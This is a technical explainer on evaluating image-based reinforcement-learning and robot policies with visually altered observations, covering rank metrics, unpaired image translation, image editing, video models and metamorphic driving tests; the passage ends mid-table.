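# Testing reinforcement learning policies on altered images: when the results are valid

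## What it means to test a policy by changing only what it sees

In reinforcement learning, a computer program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the program observes to the action it takes. Policies for games, cars and robots often take images from a screen or a camera as input, and these images vary in ways that have nothing to do with the task. For example, a robot that can pick up cups from a kitchen table in daylight may miss the same cups in lamplight because the pixels differ.

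Researchers can look for failures of this kind by altering the images and leaving the rest of the task unchanged. They repaint a simulated table, move a lamp, or run each frame through software that makes a simulated image look like a photograph. Much of the work concerns robots and cars whose policies learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, and the same tests apply to them. Testing on altered images costs much less than real-world trials, but it is hard to know what the scores imply for the *original domain*, the images (simulated or real) on which we want to know how the policy behaves.

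### One step of a simple game

*Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple two-dimensional platform game in which a figure runs to the right past obstacles. The *state* is the full situation at one moment, including where the figure and the obstacles are. The *observation* is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. The *action* is a pair of numbers, one for sideways speed and one for the force of a jump. The *reward* grows with forward progress and drops sharply with vertical movement. An *episode* is one run of the game from start to finish, and the *return* is the total reward over that run, usually with later rewards given less weight.

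The policy never has direct access to the state. An *observation function* turns the state into an image, and the policy works from the image. The game's *dynamics* then turn the state and the action into the next state. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write one such step as a product of probabilities:

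$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\;p(o\mid s)\;p(a\mid s,o)\;p(s'\mid s,a)\;p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

Here $s$ is the state, $o$ the image, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state and $r$ the reward. The factors on the right describe how the state arises, how it looks, what the policy does, what happens next and what reward follows. A *visual domain shift* changes the observation function $p(o\mid s)$ and leaves the other factors unchanged. In the platform game, Zelezetsky and colleagues create such a shift by swapping the background, adding look-alike figures that the player does not control, or repainting the player's own figure.

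The same game can also change in ways that are not visual. Weaker gravity changes the dynamics, starting the figure between two obstacles changes the starting state, and rewarding coins instead of progress changes the reward function. Wibowo and colleagues add changes in how the policy runs, such as lower numerical precision. They treat these changes separately because success under one kind is poor evidence of success under another. In the published benchmarks and small grid games they examined, the ranking of methods depended on which component had changed, and no method came first throughout.

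A change to the observation function can be harder to detect than a change of wallpaper. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has an accurate camera. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera mirrors the scene. The camera shows "left" 70 percent of the time in both situations, so opening images collected before and after the change look the same, although each image now corresponds to the opposite position. The reversal can be detected only when the agent moves. This matters for any method that learns to alter images from two unpaired collections, because the collections can look alike even when the relation between image and state has changed.

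Zelezetsky and colleagues avoid such cases by definition. They allow the observation function to differ only in aspects irrelevant to the task, such as texture, background and lighting, and measure the damage as a visual generalisation gap:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{vis}}(\pi)=\left|J_{\mathrm{train}}(\pi)-J_{\mathrm{eval}}(\pi)\right|$$

where $J$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on the training images or on the altered ones. The gap needs the returns printed beside it. As *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero.

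### Three reasons to alter the image

A *visual variant* is a version of the environment with altered images. One use of visual variants is to check robustness. The tester picks changes that the policy ought to tolerate, so a drop in return counts against the policy.

Another purpose is to stand in for a domain that is expensive to test. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built simulated versions of two robot setups for policies trained by imitation on real robot data. They pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and tuned the textures of the objects and the arm. They wanted policies to rank in the same order in simulation as on the real robots, and did not aim to reproduce real behaviour exactly.

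The remaining purpose is to find out which cues a policy uses. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) proposes randomising the textures of objects and backgrounds to measure how much a policy relies on appearance. Li and colleagues came across such reliance in Octo-Base, an open-source robot policy. It never succeeded when the simulated arm had its untuned surface, but succeeded 29.3 percent of the time with one of the tuned surfaces, even though the arm's appearance has no bearing on the task. They then wrapped a real arm in gift paper and found that Octo-Base was more sensitive to the change than RT-1-X, a policy trained on the same dataset.

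A test result can be valid for one purpose and not for another. If the figure in the platform game stops running when the background turns bright pink, the tester learns that the policy depends on the background, but very little about how well it would do in a game set in a forest. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five vision-language-action policies, which take images and a written instruction and output robot movements, in simulators and on a real arm. After the policies were fine-tuned on 20 demonstrations per task inside one simulator, the simulated scores still ranked them reasonably well, but were a worse guide than before to which kinds of change (in appearance, layout, wording or objects) hurt each policy most. An engineer could therefore have used those scores to choose between policies, but not reliably to find their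 weak points.

The American standards for educational testing attach validity to a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, not to the test itself. Three professional bodies have published these standards jointly since 1966, according to *Testing Standards*, a page of the National Council on Measurement in Education. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) applies the same rule to AI and asks for evidence on "the claim and use at issue", beyond good predictive performance.

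### When behaviour has to match

A variant is the best stand-in for the original domain when the policy behaves the same way in both. If episodes start from the same states, three conditions together guarantee this. The altered image must show the same task-relevant state as the original. The policy must respond to both images with the same action, or with the same probability for each action. The dynamics must be unchanged, so that the same action in the same state has the same consequences. If these conditions hold at the first frame, the next frame shows the same state in both versions, and the same reasoning applies to every later frame, though small mismatches can build up over the episode.

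A low score does not show which condition has failed. An image generator may paint over an obstacle, so that the figure runs into something the policy could not detect. The figure may also run into an obstacle that is still plainly visible but has a new colour. The return is equally bad in both cases, but the policy is at fault only in the second. Someone checking robustness therefore has to establish that the image preserves the state before blaming the policy. The check then measures whether the policy responds the same way, whereas anyone using a stand-in has to assume that it does or find evidence elsewhere.

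When a tester only re-renders a simulator's output, the dynamics are guaranteed to stay the same. They can differ when the tester compares a simulator with a physical robot, or when a video model generates each new frame, because the model then also determines the consequences of each action.

### Four levels of agreement

*Behaviour agreement*, the extent to which a policy acts alike on original and altered images, can be measured at several levels of detail. A single-frame test makes the finest comparison by giving the policy both versions of the same frame and comparing the actions it outputs. A closed-loop test lets each action affect what the policy sees next, and compares trajectories, the whole paths that the episodes take. Yang and colleagues suggest comparing them by "trajectory divergence", a statistical distance between a set of simulated runs and a set of real ones. The success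 rate, the share of episodes in which the policy completes the task, is a coarser measure. The coarsest is the ranking of several policies, which cannot be applied to a single policy.

If policies take the same actions in every state on the original and altered images, and the dynamics are equal, then their trajectories, success rates and rankings are also the same. The converse does not hold, because equal success rates do not imply the same actions or even the same outcomes in each episode. A policy could succeed in six of ten episodes on the original images and six of the same ten on the altered ones, but succeed on both in only two. The outcome would then differ in eight episodes. The policy can also behave differently in episodes with the same outcome, since a robot that never grasps the cup and one that drops it halfway both score zero.

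*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) provides a real example of the levels diverging. Hickok ran five systems on 45 matched table layouts, in a simulator and on a low-cost robot arm. Four were vision-language-action policies fine-tuned on simulated human demonstrations. The fifth was a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which wrote code to move the arm and used one of the four policies for grasping.

| System | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Difference in points |
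|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

The systems rank in the same order in both columns, but their success rates differ widely between the columns, by amounts that vary by system. Depending on the system, simulated and real episodes with the same layout had the same outcome between 56 and 91 percent of the time. Of the 67 pairs with different outcomes, 57 were successes in simulation and failures on the real arm. Physical differences, as well as appearance, could explain these gaps, because the real plastic bin weighed much less than the simulated one and was easier to knock aside, and many of the larger objects were smaller in simulation than in reality. The table therefore illustrates the levels of agreement but cannot isolate the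 effect of a visual shift.

### Correlation and rank violation

Studies usually condense such a table into one or more of three numbers. Let $R_i$ be the success rate of policy $i$ in the original domain and $T_i$ its rate in the test, with means $\bar R$ and $\bar T$ over $N$ policies. The *Pearson correlation* is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (T_i-\bar T)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (T_i-\bar T)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}$$

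It runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the points $(T_i,R_i)$ lie on a rising straight line. The *Spearman correlation*, written $\rho$, is the same calculation using the policies' ranks instead of their rates, so 1 means the two rankings are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Li and colleagues found both wanting. Pearson's $r$ penalises a test that orders the policies perfectly but along a curve, and it swings on small amounts of noise when the policies are about equally good. Spearman's $\rho$ ignores margins, so that swapping two near-equals costs as much as swapping neighbours in the ranking that are far apart in quality. Their alternative is the *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV:

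$$V(i,j)=|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(T_i<T_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}V(i,j)$$

The bold $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if the test ranks policies $i$ and $j in the wrong order and zero otherwise, so each mistake is weighted by the true difference between the two policies. MMRV averages the worst mistake involving each policy over all policies, and lower is better.

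Suppose policies A, B and C have true success rates of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and test success rates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. The test wrongly ranks B above A, whose true rate is 0.2 higher, but correctly ranks both above C. The worst violations are 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C, so MMRV is 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13, while $\rho$ is 0.5 and $r$ is about 0.58. If A's true rate were 0.61, $\rho$ would still be 0.5, but MMRV would fall below 0.01, because swapping two policies with nearly equal true rates hardly matters.

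MMRV nominally ranges from 0 to 1, but its maximum depends on how much the policies truly differ. A test that ranked A, B and C exactly backwards would score only about 0.27, so 0.13 is a substantial error, about half the worst possible result. MMRV also does not reflect the level of the scores. Hickok's five systems have a Spearman correlation of 1.00 and an MMRV of 0.000, despite differences of up to 31 points. With 45 episodes per system, the 95 percent confidence interval for that MMRV extends to 0.169, so a serious misordering is still possible.

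Li and colleagues ranked six robot policies by action error on recorded episodes, meaning the mean squared difference between a policy's actions and the recorded ones. Averaged over three kinds of task, this ranking had an MMRV of 0.375 against real success. Closed-loop runs in their simulator with matched visuals ranked the policies more accurately, with an MMRV of 0.056. Action error here compares a policy with a demonstrator, not with itself on other images, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about inferring success from single frames.

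How much agreement a test needs, and at which level, depends on how its results are interpreted. There are four competing views. The first is that behaviour should not depend on appearance, so a policy that acts differently after a harmless visual change has a defect, however unrealistic the altered image looks. The second is that test images must match the place of use, so a result can be trusted only as far as the altered images resemble those the policy will meet. The third is that a test should be judged mainly by how well its results have predicted real outcomes, which matters more than any property of its images. The fourth is that altered images are experiments on the policy, useful because they reveal which cues it follows.

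## How altered images are made

How an altered image is made determines what a tester can assume about it. A simulator that repaints a table still computes the image from the table's stored position, whereas a neural network that repaints a photograph of a table has only learned from many examples that tables tend to stay where they are. Four methods are common, listed here roughly in order of increasing reliance on a learned model: changing the simulator's settings, translating images with a network trained on unpaired image collections, editing images from a written instruction, and generating whole video sequences.

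### Changing the simulator's settings

A simulator stores a scene as a list of objects with positions, shapes, weights and surfaces. One part of the program computes how the objects move, and another, the renderer, draws the image. To create a visual variant, an engineer changes entries that only the renderer uses, such as textures, colours and lights. The state, dynamics and reward stay the same by construction, and no learned model is involved. Engineers can also filter the finished image. In *RetinaGAN*, Ho, Rao and colleagues (2020) varied the brightness, saturation, hue, contrast and noise of simulated images this way.

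Even when the state is guaranteed to stay the same, the altered image may no longer show it. If the lamp is too dim, a cup can't be seen, although its stored position has not changed. Moving the camera, which *RL-CycleGAN* (Rao, Harris and colleagues, 2020) lists among the usual variations, can hide the cup behind the robot's arm.

Randomising the look of simulated images requires an engineer to choose what to vary, and the results still look like renderings. Rao and colleagues trained a grasping policy by reinforcement learning on plain simulator images. It succeeded in 95 percent of simulated grasps but only 21 percent of real ones. Randomising the look of the arm, objects, bin and background during training raised success on real grasps to 37 percent. Methods that made the simulated images look like photographs did much better, so a large part of the gap came from visual differences that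 the engineers had not thought to vary.

### Translating images without matched pairs

Unpaired image translation learns the change in appearance from two sets of images, such as frames from a simulator and photographs from a robot's camera. The images don't have to be matched in pairs, so the tester doesn't have to rebuild each simulated scene on a real table. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, the best-known method.

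Let $X$ be the simulated images and $Y$ the photographs. CycleGAN trains four networks together. The generator $G$ turns an image from $X$ into one that should look as if it came from $Y$, and the generator $F$ does the reverse. The discriminator $D_Y$ takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is a real photograph and not an output of $G$. The discriminator $D_X$ does the same for simulated images. The adversarial loss for $G$ and $D_Y$ is

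$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GAN}}(G,D_Y)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log D_Y(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log\big(1-D_Y(G(x))\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the images. Training adjusts $D_Y$ to make this quantity large and $G$ to make it small, so the discriminator gets better at spotting translated images while the generator gets better at producing images that pass. A mirror-image loss applies to $F$ and $D_X$.

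The adversarial loss only requires the outputs, taken together, to look like the photographs taken together. It would be satisfied if $G$ matched each simulated frame with an arbitrary photograph, as long as the overall mix came out right. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle-consistency loss, which penalises any difference between an image and its reconstruction after a round trip:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cyc}}(G,F)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big\|F(G(x))-x\big\|_1+\mathbb{E}_{y}\big\|G(F(y))-y\big\|_1$$

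The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. The full objective is the sum of the two adversarial losses and $\lambda$ times the cycle loss, with $\lambda=10$ in the experiments.

CycleGAN was tested on turning photographs of street scenes into maps that colour each pixel by what it shows (road, car, building and so on). It coloured 58 percent of pixels correctly, against 85 percent for a network trained on matched pairs. Without the cycle loss, the generator produced the same map for every photograph but still scored 53 percent, presumably because most street scenes have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides. An average score over pixels can therefore look reasonable even when the output shows nothing specific to the scene.

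Liu, Breuel and Kautz (2017), in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks*, proposed a different constraint in a system named UNIT. They assume that two corresponding images, $x_1$ in one domain and $x_2$ in the other, share a single *latent code* $z$, a compact list of numbers that describes the scene. An encoder $E_i$ for each domain computes the code from an image, and a generator $G_i$ draws an image from the code:

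$$z=E_1(x_1)=E_2(x_2),\qquad x_1=G_1(z),\qquad x_2=G_2(z)$$

UNIT translates an image from domain 1 to domain 2 by encoding it with $E_1$ and generating a new image from the code with $G_2$. In the paper's illustration, the code might stand for "car in front, trees in back", and each generator would add the colours of its own domain, such as lush green for trees in sunshine and dark green for trees in rain. To encourage a common code, the two encoders share the weights of their last layers, and the two generators share the weights of their first layers.

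UNIT has three losses for each domain. An adversarial loss and a cycle loss do much the same work as in CycleGAN. The remaining one comes from the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a slightly noisy code and then redraws it. For domain 1 it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VAE}_1}=\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_1(z\mid x_1)\,\|\,p(z)\big)-\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_1}\big[\log p_{G_1}(x_1\mid z)\big]$$

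Here $q_1(z\mid x_1)$ is the distribution of noisy codes for the image, and $p(z)$ is a standard bell-shaped distribution. The first term keeps the codes of both domains in the same region. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The second term penalises a poor redrawing. Liu and colleagues show that a shared code implies cycle consistency, but the converse does not hold. They also concede that shared weights alone cannot guarantee a common code, because the same number in the code may mean different things in the two domains.

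In a closed-loop test, either kind of translator sits between the simulator and the policy, so only the mapping from state to image depends on what the translator has learned.

### Why the losses do not single out the correct translation

A pair of CycleGAN generators can move objects to the wrong place and still do as well as a correct pair on every CycleGAN loss. Suppose a simulated table holds one cup, which is on the left in half of the images and on the right in the other half, and the photographs show the two positions equally often. A correct generator keeps the cup on the same side when it changes the image's appearance. Another generator could move every cup to the opposite side, with a reverse generator that moves it back. The translated images would look like real photographs and show the cup on each side equally often, so no discriminator could tell them from the real collection.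 The round trip would restore every image exactly, so the cycle loss would be zero. However, a robot that reached for the cup where the translated image showed it would miss every time.

UNIT's losses allow the same mistake. If "simulated, left" and "photographed, right" have the same code, UNIT can still reconstruct every image correctly, both directly from its code and after translation to the other domain and back. Shared weights may make such a code harder to learn, but they do not rule it out.

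Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved the general result. Let $\varphi$ be any reversible rearrangement of the images in $X$ that leaves their frequencies unchanged, such as the left–right swap. If $G$ and $F$ have zero loss, then so do the generators that apply $\varphi$ before $G$ and undo it after $F$, because

$$\varphi^{-1}\big(F(G(\varphi(x)))\big)=\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(x))=x$$

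Every perfect solution is related to every other in this way, so there are as many perfect solutions as there are such rearrangements. With only two possible images, a rearrangement exists when they are equally likely. With anything that varies continuously, such as position or brightness, there are always infinitely many rearrangements. For example, if a cup is equally likely to be anywhere along a table of length $c$, moving it from $x$ to $c-x$ leaves the frequencies unchanged.

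Unequal frequencies can help or harm training. If the cup is on the left in 70 percent of the images in both collections, a translator that swaps left and right would put it there in only 30 percent of the translated images, and a discriminator could detect the mismatch. But if the cup is on the left in 70 percent of the simulated images and 30 percent of the photographs, the swap matches the frequency in the photographs and the correct translation does not, so the losses favour the swap. The two collections therefore need to show the same situations about equally often.

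Trained networks do make such errors. Moriakov and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits from the same collection, where the obvious solution is to change nothing. It learned instead to turn 2 into 6 and 6 into 2. Zhu and colleagues had already observed that CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) reports mismatched content in translators based on flow matching, a newer technique that learns to move one distribution smoothly onto another, so the fault is not limited to adversarial training.

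Ordinary translators nevertheless do better than the theory guarantees. Shukla, Kesari and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Few-Shot Policy Transfer through Observation Mapping and Behavior Cloning*, built two simulated rooms that differed only in the images a wheeled robot received. A policy trained by reinforcement learning reached a box in 98 percent of episodes in one room and 2 percent in the other. They trained a CycleGAN on 4,000 images from each room and used it to teach a new policy to copy the old one's actions on translated images. A CycleGAN that mirrored the scene would have taught the new policy to turn the wrong way, but the new policy succeeded in 94 percent of episodes in the second room. When the translator was trained without a cycle loss, the success rate was 68 percent.

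Moriakov and colleagues suspect that the architecture of the networks, not the loss, usually prevents swaps. Their own digit-swapping network lacked the direct connections between early and late layers that help preserve an image's layout. Zhu and colleagues found that CycleGAN often succeeded at changing colour and texture but had little success with shape. This tendency is somewhat reassuring for testers who only want to change the appearance of surfaces, but it does not rule out swaps.

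The most direct remedy is to supply a few matched pairs. One pair showing the cup on the left in both domains would rule out the swap. In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) proved that a single pair is enough even in much more complicated domains, provided that the correct translation is *sparse*. This means that each part of the input affects only some parts of the output, and that each part of the input is the only one that affects every output in some group. They tested the idea by translating digits into digits rotated by 90 degrees, which makes it harder for a network to succeed by leaving the layout unchanged. The root-mean-square difference from the correct image was 0.60 for CycleGAN and 0.65 for UNIT, and fell to 0.20 with one matched pair and a penalty that favoured sparse translations. Turning outline drawings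 into photographs of rotated shoes took ten pairs, because real images meet the theorem's conditions only approximately. A robot laboratory could produce ten carefully matched scenes with modest effort.

### Adding knowledge of the task

Before this theory existed, robotics researchers tried to stop translators from altering what mattered to the task. Rao and colleagues found that a generator trained without a cycle loss deleted and added objects and blurred the position of the gripper. CycleGAN did better but still deleted some objects. It can also recover the original image from the translated one by hiding information in the translation where a policy cannot use it. One early remedy, GraspGAN, requires the translator to reproduce the simulator's record of which pixels belong to the arm, the objects and the bin, so engineers have to specify what matters for each new task.

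RL-CycleGAN takes this information from reinforcement learning itself. It uses a *Q-function*, $Q(x,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in the situation that image $x$ shows. The policy chooses the action with the highest value. Training involves two such functions, $Q_{\mathrm{sim}}$ for simulated-looking images and $Q_{\mathrm{real}}$ for real-looking ones. For a simulated image $x$ and an action $a$, the method computes three values:

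$$q=Q_{\mathrm{sim}}(x,a),\qquad q'=Q_{\mathrm{real}}(G(x),a),\qquad q''=Q_{\mathrm{sim}}(F(G(x)),a)$$

The additional loss is $(q-q')^2+(q-q'')^2+(q'-q'')^2$, plus the same three terms for a real image, so it penalizes differences between the values $q$, $q'$ and $q''$. Changes to lighting and texture add no loss if the values stay the same, but deleting a cup changes the value of reaching for it and increases the loss.

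For the loss to reliably detect objects that the translator has moved, $Q_{\mathrm{real}}$ must train on real grasps, including their actions and rewards. Suppose the translator moves a cup from left to right. Reaching left has a high value in the simulator's data, but real grasps show that it fails when the cup is on the right, which moves $q'$ away from $q$. If $Q_{\mathrm{real}}$ trained only on translated images, it could learn to value reaching left when the cup appears on the right, and the loss would not detect the error.

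RetinaGAN replaces the Q-function with an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object and names it. Ho and colleagues trained the detector on labelled simulated and real images, then froze it. While the CycleGAN trains, an extra loss penalises any change in the boxes or names between an image, its translation and its reconstruction. The method needs no reward, so it also works for policies that learn by imitation.

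Both teams used reinforcement learning to train grasping policies on altered simulator images and tested the policies on real robots in 2020. The results in the two columns below come from different robots and tasks, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

| Images used to train the policy | Real grasp success, Rao and colleagues | Real grasp success, Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, unaltered or nearly so | 21% | 18.9% |
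| Simulator, randomised appearance | 37% | 41.1% |
| CycleGAN | 61% | 67.8% |
| GraspGAN | 63% | not tested |
| RL-CycleGAN | 70% | 68.9% |
| RetinaGAN | not tested | 80.0% |

Rao and colleagues ran about 400 grasps per method, enough to make RL-CycleGAN's nine-point gain over CycleGAN fairly convincing. When they also trained the policy itself on real grasps, RL-CycleGAN raised success from 87 to 94 percent with 580,000 real grasps and from 15 to 75 percent with only 5,000. Ho and colleagues ran 90 grasps per method, so each success rate has a standard error of four to five points, and RetinaGAN's 11-point lead over RL-CycleGAN is suggestive but not decisive. The comparison also put RL-CycleGAN at a disadvantage, because its Q-function came from a task in which the robot could pick up any object, while the test required a particular one.

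RetinaGAN also helped with other tasks. A policy for pushing an upright bottle failed in all ten real attempts after training on plain simulation, but succeeded in nine of ten after training on RetinaGAN's images. Ho and colleagues also trained policies by imitation to open conference-room doors. Policies trained on plain simulation never succeeded, while training on a mixture of unaltered simulated and real demonstrations led to 75 percent success. Replacing some of the simulated images with one RetinaGAN's output raised success only slightly, to 76.7 percent. Using images from three separately trained RetinaGANs raised it to 96.6 percent, even without real demonstrations in the policy's training.

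These results concern training, and testing requires more accurate images. A policy can learn well from a large set of images even if translation has removed an object from a few frames, because the other frames outweigh them. In a test, each such frame can cause a failure that is not due to a flaw in the policy.

Using task knowledge also risks making the test circular. *Toward Generalized Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robot Learning* (Ho and Rao, 2021) describes RL-CycleGAN's joint training as a way to ensure that the robot's actions are the same on the original and adapted images, which is very close to what a robustness test is meant to measure. If the Q-function depends on the colour of the table, the extra loss discourages the translator from changing that colour, so the test images leave out the change that would expose the policy's weakness. A second policy, which relies on shadows that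 the Q-function ignores, gets no such protection. The first policy may then appear more robust only because its own Q-function helped to shape the test images.

Rao and colleagues froze the translator and then trained their final policy from scratch. This weakens this link but does not remove it, because the new policy learned the same task by the same method. A detector is less likely to favor one policy over another, but it outputs only bounding boxes and object names, so a translator could turn a mug's handle to the other side without changing either.

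### Translating between groups of game images

CycleGAN needs someone to define the two collections of images. *Bootstrap State Representation using Style Transfer for Better Generalization* (Rahman and Xue, 2022) introduces Thinker, a method that finds the groups automatically in images from a single game. Thinker was designed for training policies, but it could also generate visual variants for a test.

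Thinker first collects images by playing with a randomly initialised policy. An image-recognition network reduces each image to 1,000 numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorts the images by these numbers into groups, usually three. A single generator $G(x,c)$ then learns to redraw image $x$ in the look of group $c$. Its discriminator has two outputs, one for whether the image is real and one for which group it belongs to. A reconstruction loss plays the part of cycle consistency:

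$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|x-G(G(x,c),c')\big\|_1$$

where $c'$ is the group from which $x$ came. During training, Thinker redraws each new observation in the look of another group, chosen at random, and the policy learns from the redrawn images. Rahman and Xue tried it on four games from Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels: Maze, CaveFlyer, Dodgeball and Jumper. It generalised better to unseen levels than the same learning algorithm without it. On Dodgeball, the common trick of randomly cropping the images made matters worse, because cropping removed parts of the scene that the policy needed.

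In Thinker, style means whatever the images in a group have in common. If the groups differ in background colour, the generator learns to change the background. If one group consists mostly of open mazes and another of narrow ones, the group-membership loss rewards the generator for moving walls. Rahman and Xue recommend the method for levels that differ in colour and texture, and expect difficulties where levels differ in structure. A tester would have to inspect the groups before assuming that the redrawn images differ from the originals only in appearance.

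### Editing an image from a written instruction

With an image editor that follows instructions, the tester supplies a picture and a sentence such as "make the table dark wood". The editor needs no collection of target images, so the tester can ask for a look that nobody has photographed. Many such editors are diffusion models. Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to images and teaching a network to predict the noise. The trained network can then start from noise and remove it in steps to produce an image, guided by text at each step. For editing, the network also receives the original picture, and it learns from examples that each contain an original, an instruction and the edited result.

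When a model edits an image, very little is guaranteed to stay the same. If the tester marks the region to be changed with a mask, the software can copy all the other pixels from the original, so an obstacle outside that region stays unchanged. Inside the region, the position and shape of everything depend on the model. A mask doesn't help with a change of lighting, which affects the whole picture. Written instructions also leave much open. An instruction to make a kitchen look old may produce worn tiles, but it may equally produce extra pots on the table, which changes the layout as well as the appearance.

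Editing works directly on photographs from the original domain, so the tester does not need a simulator. RoboART, a system for predicting where robot policies will fail, uses images edited this way. Recorded photographs allow only single-frame tests, because they do not show what would happen after a new action. In a closed-loop test, the editor has to alter each new frame as it arrives, while the simulator or the real world still determines the dynamics. The same editing instruction may then make a table a slightly different brown in every frame, and this flicker is an unintended disturbance.

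### Generating the whole sequence

A video model can replace the simulator altogether. It takes one or more starting frames and the policy's action, and generates what the camera would show next. The policy then chooses its next action based on the generated frame, and the process repeats. To create a visual variant, the tester can edit the starting frame and have the model keep the new look in later frames. An evaluator that Google DeepMind built on its video model Veo uses this method.

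A video model has to learn both the dynamics and the observation function, and its only inputs are the starting frames and the actions.

A video model can serve as a closed-loop test environment only if it interacts step by step. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, distinguish such models from those that merely continue a video and those that accept a sequence of actions. Some models predict pixels directly, while others predict a compact internal state from which a decoder can generate the frame. That state is the model's estimate and need not match the state of any real scene.

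Wu and colleagues also distinguish temporal coherence, meaning that neighbouring frames fit together smoothly, from consistency of the depicted world. A red cup might pass behind the robot's arm and emerge a little further to the left, without a visible jump. A policy that then misses the cup has encountered a change in dynamics as well as appearance. The return is also harder to obtain than in a simulator, because the video has no stored cup position from which to compute a reward. A person or another model has to judge from the generated video whether the robot succeeded.

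## The view that behaviour should not depend on appearance

After altering an image, the tester needs a rule for what counts as a failure. The simplest is that the policy should act as it did on the original image. If the cup is in the same place and only the table has changed colour, a robot has no reason to move differently, so any difference in its movements is a fault. A tester can apply this rule without knowing the best movement or whether tables of that colour exist.

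Tests of this kind take little work to make, because nobody has to label the altered images with the right action. Recordings from an afternoon's driving can supply thousands of tests. A failure is informative even when the altered image is unrealistic. If a car steers differently when the trees are recoloured purple, then the colour of trees affects its steering, and real trees change colour every autumn. A pass is weaker evidence, because a policy that ignores purple trees may still react to red ones.

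### Testing without knowing the correct answer

Software engineers often have no independent way to tell whether a program's output is correct, a difficulty they call the *oracle problem*. *Metamorphic testing*, which dates from 1998, gets round it by comparing two outputs of the same program. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, define a *metamorphic relation* for a program $P$ and inputs $x$ and $y$ as a rule of the form

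$$r_{\mathrm{in}}(x,y)\;\Rightarrow\;r_{\mathrm{out}}\big(P(x),P(y)\big)$$

If two inputs are related in a certain known way, their outputs must also be related in a known way. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the sine function. A tester may not know the sine of 1.3 but does know that $\sin(-x)=-\sin(x)$, so if a program returns 0.96 for 1.3 and −0.91 for −1.3, at least one answer is wrong.

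In driving, let $x$ be a camera image, $\pi(x)$ the policy's steering angle, and $\tau(x)$ the same image with rain added. The relation is

$$\big|\pi(\tau(x))-\pi(x)\big|\le\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 10 degrees, and that the policy steers 4 degrees left on the dry image and 17 degrees left on the rainy one. The difference of 13 degrees breaks the relation. If the same angle is correct for both images, the policy must be wrong by at least 6.5 degrees on one of them, although the tester knows neither the correct angle nor which image caused the larger error.

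A policy that always steers straight ahead never breaks this relation. Gross and colleagues point out that satisfying a metamorphic relation is necessary but not sufficient for correctness, so testers also need an ordinary measure of competence.

Some evidence suggests that consistency checks can replace correct labels when the aim is to find failures. Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, studied a network that labels the terrain in images of Mars. They searched for difficult images in two ways, one using the correct labels and the other checking only whether the network's output stayed consistent when they flipped the image. Both searches found failures of similar severity, and retraining on either set of images improved the network equally. The network labels pixels but does not control anything, so the result may not fully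 apply to policies.

### Driving tests, from filters to generated scenes

DeepTest, published in 2018, applied the idea to driving with simple image operations. It changed brightness, contrast and blur, rotated and stretched images, and added rain and fog effects. Zhang and colleagues objected that its rain was only a set of lines drawn over the picture. They argued that a tester cannot easily tell from such images whether a failure comes from the driving model or the test.

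Their own system, DeepRoad, used UNIT to translate sunny highway images into scenes with snow and heavy rain, with YouTube videos as examples of the weather. They tested three steering models trained on recordings of human driving. The table gives the number of images on which the steering angle changed by more than each tolerance.

| Weather | Model | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
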